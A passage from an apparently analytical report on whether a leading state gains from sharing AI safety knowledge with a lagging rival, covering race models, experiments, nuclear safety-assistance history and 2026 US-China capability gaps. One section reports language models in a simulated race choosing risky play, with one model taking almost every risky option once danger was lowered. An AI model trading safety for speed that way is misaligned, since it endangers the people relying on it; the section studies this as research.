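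If neither state changes its speed, the same stakes determine how the benefit of safety knowledge is divided. Under the compute floor in the earlier table, adopting half of the leader's safety progress cuts total risk from 90 to 35 per cent. With equal shares of control, that cut is worth 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 to each state. If the leader expects 60 per cent of control, it gains 1.87 and the laggard 1.43. The leader gains more because it has more to lose, as in the worked example with the reckless laggard.

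A longer lead can help such an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond to cheating. A laggard six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement at the usual monitoring cost. But if a longer lead also means the leader can expect more control, the laggard has less reason to cooperate. Gan varies the length of the lead and the leader's expected control separately and does not model the link between them.

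### A laggard that cannot use safety to go faster

In Gan's model, the laggard's progress depends on its own research and what it copies from the leader, but not on its safety knowledge. Making its systems safer therefore never speeds it up. The laggard behaves like a state at its technical ceiling, and the model's design guarantees that every transfer of safety knowledge helps the leader. The results cannot show whether the leader should share with a laggard that is holding back because it has reached its safety limit.

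The single-developer model gives some idea of what would change. There, Gan studies a developer that keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling *c* and slows down whenever it reaches it. Its speed is then

d*F*/d*t* = [*c*e^*S* − *h*(*F*)]/*k*(*F*),

up to the fastest pace it can manage. More safety knowledge now means faster progress. With the ceiling that Gan uses, about 5 per cent a month, the developer needs *S* to reach 1.38 before it may even operate a system halfway up the capability scale. That takes 16 months of learning at the leader's ordinary rate and 32 months at the laggard's.

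The ceiling delays the developer by up to 12 months over the whole race if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate. If it is half as productive, the delay is 25 months when Gan adjusts the underlying danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, and about 33 months when the danger of each system stays the same. The second version is closer to the laggard's situation, because the laggard's systems are as dangerous as the leader's before accounting for safety knowledge. On that comparison, raising a cautious laggard to the leader's rate of learning could shorten its delay by up to 21 months, more than three times the assumed lead.

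The actual saving would probably be smaller. Gan's single developer does research as fast as the leader, but the laggard is much slower and would often reach its technical ceiling before using all of the new freedom. A laggard that was holding back would also be less dangerous to begin with than the one in the spillover table, leaving less risk for the shared knowledge to remove.

But the leader would still get some safety in return for the lost lead. A monthly ceiling limits the danger in each month but not over the whole race, and a developer that advances slowly for years is exposed to that danger for longer. With the danger of each system held fixed, the developer that learns at full speed finishes sooner and has a total risk of about 65 per cent under the ceiling, compared with 88 per cent for the one that learns at half speed. This differs from the worked example, where the limit applied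 to each system rather than each month.

A faster laggard would also change the leader's best response. In the two-state simulations, the leader can pause for 12 months because the laggard needs that long to catch up. If shared safety knowledge let a cautious laggard catch up in eight months, the leader would have to end its pause four months earlier or accept being overtaken. With a shorter pause, it would do less safety research at the start of the race, when that research protects every later system. Whether the exchange still benefited the leader would depend on its enmity, which doesn't affect the risk figures in Gan's simulations.

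## Experiments on being ahead and being behind

The models predict that a laggard will give up, wait or cut corners, depending on the payoffs their designers chose. Experiments can show what people do when they are behind. If the lagging side tends to take more risks, the leader has more to gain from making that side's systems safer.

### A race between pairs of people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a test for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and told them they represented rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize worth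 £2, and tied players split it.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer this loss. Players saw each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gamble in an earlier task, to affect how often people chose Unsafe, but found no link. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe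 64 per cent of the time.

The other results come from exploratory analysis. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. When the race was roughly level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind. The result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the regression accounts for each player's first-round choice, and is not significant without that adjustment (coefficient −0.238, *p* = 0.113).

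The association also depends on what the players did in the previous round. The estimates below are sums of the coefficients that Fernández Domingos and Han report.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were ahead seem to have been more likely to choose Unsafe again after an Unsafe choice. One likely reason is that everyone started level and Unsafe was the faster option, so the players in front were often those who took risks anyway. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. When the regressions leave out the interaction between previous choices and position, they show no significant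 effect of being ahead. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence, and its authors warn against treating the associations as causal.

The rules also gave players with no hope of catching up a reason to take risks, because Unsafe always earned more in the round itself and a loser never suffered a setback. In contrast, an accident with a lagging state's own system would harm that state even if it was losing the race.

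### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves, and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average.

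People also varied much more than most of the models did. A clustering method found eleven common patterns of play, and the human players showed all eleven. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them.

The AI models responded differently to their position in the race. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice. The gap between the players accounted for 14 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 44 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 per cent.

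Even GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, with the model choosing Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last, perhaps because its riskier runs had pulled ahead. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, far more than position did.

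It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. These results are therefore poor evidence about how people or governments would behave.

### How much of a safety gain players used up

The different risk levels can also represent a safety advance available to both sides. Cutting the maximum risk from 90 to 10 per cent is like giving both players a method that removes eight-ninths of the danger. Multiplying each maximum by how often players chose Unsafe gives roughly the risk an average player would face on winning.

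| Players | Unsafe choices at 90% maximum | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum | Average risk on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 64% | 51% to 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 12% | 13% to 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 100% | 49% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | almost none | almost all | about 0% to about 10% |

People's choices offset very little of the safety gain. Claude Opus 5's choices more than offset it, leaving it in more danger than before, because it avoided Unsafe when the risk was high and chose it almost every time when the risk was low. It behaved like a cautious state whose safety limit no longer constrains it.

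The result from human players is encouraging for a leader considering sharing safety research, but the game made risk compensation difficult. Players had only two speeds, so those who already chose Unsafe could not go any faster, much like a state at its technical ceiling. The comparison also involves different groups of people, recruited months apart and with different mixes of nationalities.

### Trailing competitors in tournaments

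Economists have long studied contests in which the best performer takes the prize. Their theory predicts that front runners will play safe while those behind gamble to catch up. In a controlled experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) found that trailing players did take significantly more risk than front runners, and that they took more risk the further behind they were.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found a different pattern among professionals competing for large rewards. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. This is closer to the theory that laggards cut corners while they still have a chance and give up when they don't. The two studies' results differ on whether a laggard takes more risk as the gap grows, but in both, a close pursuer takes more risk than the leader.

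In *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, Lee and Wang (2012) model two-person contests in which the player in front sometimes does best with a risky tactic too. In their laboratory test, players' choices matched the model's predictions 78 per cent of the time.

Seeing others take risks may matter as much as being ahead or behind. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of players followed it in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Players took less risk when they no longer saw what the winners had done and when they had fewer rivals. Together with the response to a rival's Unsafe choices in the race experiment, this suggests that safety cooperation could be dangerous if it shows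 each side how much risk the other is taking. The same openness could calm a race if it showed that the other side was being careful.

### Exercises with officials and experts

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND policy exercise in which experienced people played advisers to an American president. In the scenario, China started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and a leading American company later claimed to have built it. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

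So the fear of falling behind can also push a leader to hurry. But RAND did not assign these worries at random, and participants who already favoured a race may have played down the safety risks to justify it. More runs would not solve that problem. RAND has held 52 across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to its researcher Rich Girven.

In other games, leaders try to slow the laggard. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI races, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to limit its technical capabilities, and the moderator warned that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

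A laggard might also bargain instead of racing. In online notes on AI tabletop games, including *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, one player thinks China was in a rough position but could have been bolder, and wants to see whether it could win by pushing harder for a deal early on.

### The missing experiment

Together, the experiments moderately support the idea that a close pursuer is often the riskier side. That would make the pursuer's safety more valuable to the leader, provided that the pursuer's accidents also threatened the leader. In the race experiment, however, each player's risk affected only that player, and no one could share a safety method. The Unsafe option was both faster and riskier, so the results cannot show whether players were matching their rival's speed or its carelessness. A shared method would separate the two by letting a laggard move just as fast with less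 danger.

A modified version of the game could measure how much each side gains from sharing. Researchers would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a small or large head start, so that leads no longer depended on past risk-taking. In half the pairs, an accident by either player would wipe out both players' earnings. Within each combination of head start size and accident rule, half the trailing players would receive a method that halved the risk of every choice. Each side's gain from sharing would be the difference between its earnings in pairs where the trailing player received the method and in pairs where they did not.

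Players would need several speeds to choose from, so that a cautious laggard could use added safety to go faster. Some trailing players could have a speed limit that stopped them from speeding up after the transfer. If the models are right, leaders should gain from sharing with speed-limited players when the hazard is shared, and may lose from sharing with laggards who are free to speed up.

The experiment would be large but affordable. In the existing study, the 10 and 60 per cent groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation in how often they chose Unsafe. The new experiment would need about 135 pairs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size among trailing players at the usual significance level. Combining two head starts with private or shared risk and transfer or no transfer gives eight conditions, or about 1,080 pairs. Fernández Domingos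 and Han paid each participant £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. At those rates, the participants would cost at most about £15,000. Adding the speed limit to half the pairs in each condition would double the number of pairs needed.

Another version could let leaders decide whether to share. Some might refuse a transfer that would raise their own earnings because it would help their rival more. The number who refused would roughly measure *k*, the weight that Grieco's formula puts on relative gains. The players could include both online volunteers and officials and advisers like those in the RAND exercises. Neither group would be risking a country's survival, and a two-player game leaves out the institutions through which governments decide, so the size of the effects might not carry over to states even if their direction did.

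## Historical cases of nuclear safety assistance

Governments have previously had to decide whether to share safety technology for nuclear weapons. Much of the record concerns the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from detonating unless someone enters the right code. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy committed the United States to buying these locks for all the nuclear weapons it stationed with NATO commands. Over the next four decades, American officials described the lock to the Soviet Union, refused it to China, and argued about whether to offer it to Pakistan.

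### The Soviet Union

*Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), a study by American officers at Harvard, quotes the scholar Dan Caldwell on how the first transfer happened. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert. The Kennedy administration thought this was partly because Soviet leaders did not trust their own control over the weapons. That December, an assistant to the defence secretary described the American lock in general terms at a symposium in Michigan. American scientists reportedly explained it to Soviet colleagues at a conference in Yugoslavia the next year. Caldwell's account suggests that Washington shared less than the "basic designs" that Bucknall and colleagues mention.

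If the administration was right about the crisis, the Soviet Union was a cautious laggard, and good locks on its weapons might let it go further in the next one. Kennedy's officials shared the idea anyway, apparently because they thought firm civilian control of Soviet weapons served both countries and feared an unauthorised launch more than a readier enemy.

The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its shorter-range nuclear weapons and similar devices to its long-range ones. In the 1980s, the commander of its missile forces acknowledged receiving the early American information. Frketic and colleagues leave open whether that information made a difference. The crisis had given Soviet leaders their own reasons to tighten control, and they showed no interest when American negotiators were later prepared to say more about the locks. The United States may therefore have gained little from sharing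 the information, though it also gave up very little by doing so in a speech that kept to general terms.

### China and Pakistan

The Clinton administration kept the lock from China in the early 1990s because it feared teaching China too much about American weapons, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007). After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering the lock to Pakistan. Many government nuclear experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most exposed to terrorists. Others raised the same worry about secrets, and the administration decided that the law forbade the transfer. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their warheads.

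Washington instead spent almost $100 million over six years on other help, including training and equipment such as fencing. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) explains that American officials could often share equipment with some use outside nuclear weapons, but not equipment useful only in weapons. This restriction excluded the lock, even though its sole purpose is to prevent an explosion.

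Reporters disagreed about whether the idea behind the lock reached Pakistan anyway. Robert Windrem of NBC reported that in 2003 the United States secretly gave Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop their own version. The *New York Times* reported only that Washington had shared ideas, without naming the country that received them. Windrem told CJR that any country able to build a bomb can easily build the lock, so the distinction between ideas and hardware matters little for security. If so, sharing only the general idea gives the recipient most of the benefit and reveals much less about the leader's own weapons.

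*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, focuses on how complexity affects transfers of nuclear safety technology. A general description can be enough to share a simple device, but a complex one also requires practical know-how. Scientists pass on that know-how by working together, which takes more trust and exposes more secrets.

Little evidence suggests that safety worries were limiting the size of Pakistan's arsenal. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, describes the arsenal as large and still growing, and credits substantial American help with making it largely secure in peacetime. The United States benefited from a lower risk of theft. Any military disadvantage from a more confident Pakistan would have fallen mainly on India, which had no part in the decision.

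It is hard to say how much the United States gained. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) notes a debate over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details made the aid less effective. A former official quoted in the NZ Herald said "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistan's Foreign Office disputed the American reports. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), it said Pakistan had been learning from other countries' best practices within clear "red lines". In Tan's model, reassurance would weaken the leader's motive to move first. Pakistan's secrecy shows how a transfer could reduce the danger without giving the leader that reassurance.

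China was more open in some areas, and both countries learned from the exchange. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home so that Los Alamos could study how explosions there would shake the ground, which helps outsiders estimate the size of a test.

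Hecker credits cooperation with helping China build modern reactor regulation and improve the security of its nuclear materials. China is also moving towards near-parity with the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons, but Hecker rejects the common American view that its progress came mainly from copying and theft. China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, when it had almost no scientific contact with the West. Hecker thinks losing Soviet help in the late 1950s made the Chinese programme more successful. He spent years in the American weapons complex and clearly favours cooperation, but the test dates support the narrower point that withholding knowledge did not stop a determined laggard.

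NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation, reports that political rivalry between the two governments has derailed official engagement, ten years after they opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

### Russia after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried that its weapons and nuclear materials would end up with other states or criminals. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid to dismantle weapons, make transport and storage safer, protect nuclear materials and create new jobs for weapons scientists. Frketic and colleagues put the money available for 1992 to 1995 at $1.27 billion and count 38 agreed projects in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

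The leader clearly gained in this case. Poor security had not stopped Russia from keeping weapons in service, so better security gave it little new military freedom. The programme also destroyed weapons that might have threatened the United States. Russia gained too, receiving money and equipment to keep control of a dangerous stockpile.

The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls the programmes with Russia and China successful, but credits the improvement in security to each country's own efforts as well as to cooperation. Nunn-Lugar is also weak evidence about sharing safety methods alone, because its supporters presented it to Congress as a way to dismantle an enemy's weapons. Frketic and colleagues expected funding to be harder to raise for a programme that only made another country's arsenal safer.

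### When help is better than pressure or force

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, model the American choice when another state is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States can keep up the pressure to disarm, attack, or give up on prevention and help make the weapons safe. Feaver and Niou start from the premise that pressure through denying a state critical materials makes its arsenal more likely to be unsafe if it builds one anyway.

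Their answer depends partly on whether the American government is "purist" or "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons. It also depends on the new nuclear state's size, friendliness, tolerance for risk and stage of nuclear development. They distinguish four stages: before it has a weapon, before it deploys one, during deployment and at full deployment.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why these factors matter. Suppose an accidental or unauthorised explosion would cost the United States 100. The chance of one is 10 per cent without help and 2 per cent with it. The new state's possession of weapons costs the United States *N* even if nothing goes wrong. Pressure has a probability *p* of making the state disarm, and helping means giving up that chance. The expected costs are

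pressure: (1 − *p*)(*N* + 10)

help: *N* + 2.

Help is better than pressure when *p*, the chance that pressure works, is below 8/(*N* + 10). A pragmatist who sets *N* at 10 should help unless pressure has at least a 40 per cent chance of working, while a purist who sets it at 150 should keep up the pressure if it has even a 5 per cent chance. Help is also better than an attack that is certain to succeed if the harm from the attack would exceed *N* + 2. As a state moves from a first device to a deployed arsenal, pressure probably becomes less likely to work and an attack more dangerous, so the case for help grows stronger.

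Feaver and Niou model relations with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side acts partly to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea would prefer that no type of US government attack, and the United States would prefer that no type of North Korean government deploy weapons. An early offer of safety help could therefore backfire by suggesting that Washington will tolerate the weapons. Frketic and colleagues reply that a state commits itself to a costly weapons programme long before anyone considers helping with safety, so the offer is unlikely to affect that decision. Their reply is convincing for a state that already has warheads, but weaker for one still deciding whether to deploy them.

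### Safer weapons may also be readier weapons

Frketic and colleagues accept that safety assistance has a military downside. A state that trusts its safeguards may be willing to keep its weapons at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation. They cite strong evidence that Israel and India kept their warheads in separate parts, which is the simplest way to prevent an accident. A government that kept its warheads disassembled for safety might assemble them once it had reliable locks.

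American accidents show how a safety device can replace restraint. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosive in some of the bombs detonated and scattered radioactive material. According to Frketic and colleagues, a less sensitive explosive would probably have prevented those blasts. A rule against flying nuclear weapons in peacetime would have done the same, but an air force with the safer explosive has less reason to accept that rule. Similarly, the 1962 White House order requiring locks covered weapons that the United States had yet to send to NATO commands, so the locks accompanied further deployment.

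Suppose a state has 100 warheads and keeps 10 assembled, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident per year. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. A device that cuts the risk per warhead to a tenth lets the state assemble all 100 at the same total risk, and its rival then faces ten times as many assembled warheads. If the state assembles only 30 with the device, the total risk falls by 70 per cent.

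If greater readiness harms the United States by *R*, the earlier formula changes, and help is better only when *p* is below (8 − *R*)/(*N* + 10). At an *R* of 4, the pragmatist's threshold falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and at 8 or more, help is never better. *R* is probably small for a recipient that tolerates a lot of risk, because it is likely to have deployed its weapons already, but could be large for a careful one.

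Frketic and colleagues think that, on balance, helping has usually been the better choice, even when tensions were high. They list measures that should add little to a rival's readiness, such as training for guards, safer lifting equipment and better-controlled storage. A leading power worried about increasing that readiness could begin with those.

### Civilian technology in return for restraint

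Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return can expect access to civilian nuclear technology. The idea goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Hecker explains that Eisenhower feared the unregulated spread of nuclear power would lead to weapons, and thought sharing under strict rules was safer. Mao Zedong dismissed Atoms for Peace as imperialist propaganda, and China joined the treaty only in 1992.

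This exchange, on which Stafford and Trager based their model, is a poor test of sharing safety methods because the leaders mostly offered general capability. Critics have good evidence that some of it helped countries move towards developing weapons. Frketic and colleagues report a general view that Atoms for Peace unintentionally assisted Israel by training its scientists and building it a small reactor. Pakistan drew on several foreign sources, and the Congressional Research Service lists reports that it received uranium enrichment technology from Europe and a weapon blueprint from China. Enrichment can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so knowing how to do it has military value whatever a country promises to use it for.

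The treaty also made it harder to help other states with nuclear safety. Its first article forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help any other state make, acquire or gain control of nuclear weapons. Stephen Miller, a Harvard security scholar quoted by Frketic and colleagues, concluded that technical help with a new nuclear state's weapons would break the treaty even if safety were the only motive. Frketic and colleagues disagree, because making an existing weapon safer does not help anyone acquire one. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty, told CJR that the text was unclear on such assistance. The ban covers help to Pakistan but not to China, which is one of the five. This is consistent with reports that the objection to helping China was secrecy. A rule meant to stop lagging states from acquiring nuclear weapons can therefore also keep safety methods from those that acquire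 them anyway.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A lock on a nuclear weapon mainly changes how confidently a government can deploy a working weapon, without making it more powerful or accurate. AI safety methods often have more effect on how well the technology itself works. A company may be unable to sell, and an army unable to use, an AI agent that ignores instructions or invents results. A method that makes the agent reliable could turn an impressive demonstration into a working product. The loss from sharing with a cautious laggard could therefore be much larger for AI than it was for nuclear locks.

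Extra capability may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that can already destroy its enemy benefits only to a limited extent from having more warheads ready. A lagging country that speeds up its AI development might overtake the leader, and some governments expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage.

American nuclear assistance to France illustrates the risk of sharing knowledge that serves both safety and capability. From 1973, it covered safety and control, but also smaller warheads, missile guidance and targeting. American law forbade sharing secret design data. Instead, Frketic and colleagues write, French experts explained their plans and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Participants called the method "Twenty Questions". AI researchers who discuss why a safety technique fails could similarly pass on knowledge that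 improves capabilities, even if they share no code.

Nuclear power stations may be the closest match, because a regulator can keep an unsafe reactor from operating, so safety knowledge helps determine whether a country can use the technology at all. China received American help with regulation and, by Hecker's account, is now building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, while the United States has lost much of its construction expertise. The safety help may not have caused that reversal. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety, and that the industry grew in considerable part by acquiring foreign technology. If that is right, China was a reckless laggard, and advice on regulation was among the things the United States could have shared with less harm to its own position.

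Some AI safety methods resemble the lock on a nuclear weapon. Storing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, securely protects a finished system from theft without making it more capable. The nuclear record is a much better guide to methods like this than to training techniques that make a model more dependable at everything it does.

### Which cases enter the record

Leading powers presumably help when they expect to benefit. The United States offered the Soviet Union a general description of its nuclear weapon locks and gave large sums to a weakened Russia, but it withheld the lock technology from China when it thought sharing would reveal too much. The completed transfers therefore probably make sharing look better for the leader than it would be across all rivals and methods. Recipients also choose which help to accept. Britain apparently saw the American lock and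 decided not to adopt it, while Pakistan accepted only help that stayed within limits it had set.

Secrecy also keeps some cases out of the public record. According to CJR, the *New York Times* held back its report on Pakistan for more than three years at the US government's request. Programmes that failed quietly, or gave away more than intended, may still be classified.

The usual measure of success, the absence of accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonations, is also uninformative. Frketic and colleagues suggest that assistance contributed to this perfect record, but China also had no such detonation after the United States refused to give it the lock. Suppose an arsenal without help has a 0.5 per cent chance of an accidental detonation each year, and help halves it. Over 30 years, the arsenal without help has an 86 per cent chance of a clean record, and the one with help has a 93 per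 cent chance. The benefit of even a very effective programme would therefore be almost impossible to detect by counting detonations. Near misses would be more informative, but the governments that know about them have strong reasons to keep them secret.

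## The United States and China in 2026

Outsiders can learn more about a country's AI than about its nuclear weapons. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models and test their abilities and safeguards. The leading American companies keep their best models' weights private but sell access to the models, which is enough to test their abilities. Much less is public about either country's spending on safety or how much risk its developers would accept.

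### The size of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lead in months with an index that combines many tests. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

Estimates for 2026 differ mainly because testers choose different tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking, as does *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated attacks on computer networks.

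| Source | Chinese model | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, some tests private | 8 |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | 4 to 5 |

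The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and calculates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then rescales ability so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so by this measure GPT-5.5 has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task. Yet the two were almost level on a public mathematics test, at 97 and 100 per cent. Most of the difference came from tests such as a private one in which models rewrite programs in another language, where DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

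*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may be training towards the public tests, or the private ones may cover skills that open-weight developers have neglected. In either case, public tests probably understate the lag.

Rankings based on a single skill can mislead even more. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the most capable American models at exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser.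 In 41 attempts, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so 20 times on average.

The size of the lead also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the model had not changed in the meantime. The next Chinese release will shorten the gap again. An average lead of roughly four to eight months over such cycles fits most of the evidence and agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate.

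Chinese models lead the open-weight category, but not all open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. The most capable models that nobody can withdraw after release are therefore Chinese, which gives the United States a direct interest in how safe they are.

### Whether the lead is growing

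In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored above the earlier trend, but they caution that this is only one data point.

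A lead measured in months is slow to show that the leader has sped up. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and both states have been adding 1 unit of capability a month. The leader then doubles its pace and the laggard does not. After six months, the capability gap has grown from 6 units to 12, but the lead is still six months because the laggard has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up. The lead reaches nine months only a year after the leader sped up.

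Something like this may already be happening. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. At its average pace since late 2024, 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He puts K3 about six months behind, which is fewer months than before, but writes that "the months are denser now".

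There is also evidence that the laggards are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of task models can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models were 4.4 months behind and would draw level in about 11 months if both rates continued. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and short trends in AI often don't last, so this is weak evidence for a forecast. In July, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking, and in December it concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

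METR's finding therefore suggests that the gap in capability may be widening, but there is no sign yet that the lead, measured in months, is growing. The finding covers only one American company. Chinese developers can also use AI in their own research, and they will speed up too if the techniques behind the acceleration spread.

Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too. The true lead is longer than the public one only if the American companies are holding back more than the Chinese ones, which nobody outside the companies can check.

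### What each side puts into safety

Good figures for safety staff and spending in the two countries are hard to find, so the comparison has to rely on published research, written commitments and independent tests.

American researchers do most of their AI safety work without foreign co-authors, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Their foreign co-authors are most often Chinese, as they have been since China overtook Britain in 2017. These figures cover only papers with at least one American author, so they exclude safety research that Chinese scientists do by themselves.

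Developers in both countries have made voluntary safety promises, though a promise is little evidence of what a company will do when safety becomes expensive. Several American companies wrote safety frameworks early on, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 13 more developers from various countries agreed to publish their own. In China, a research academy under the industry ministry drew up safety commitments, and 17 companies signed in the first round.

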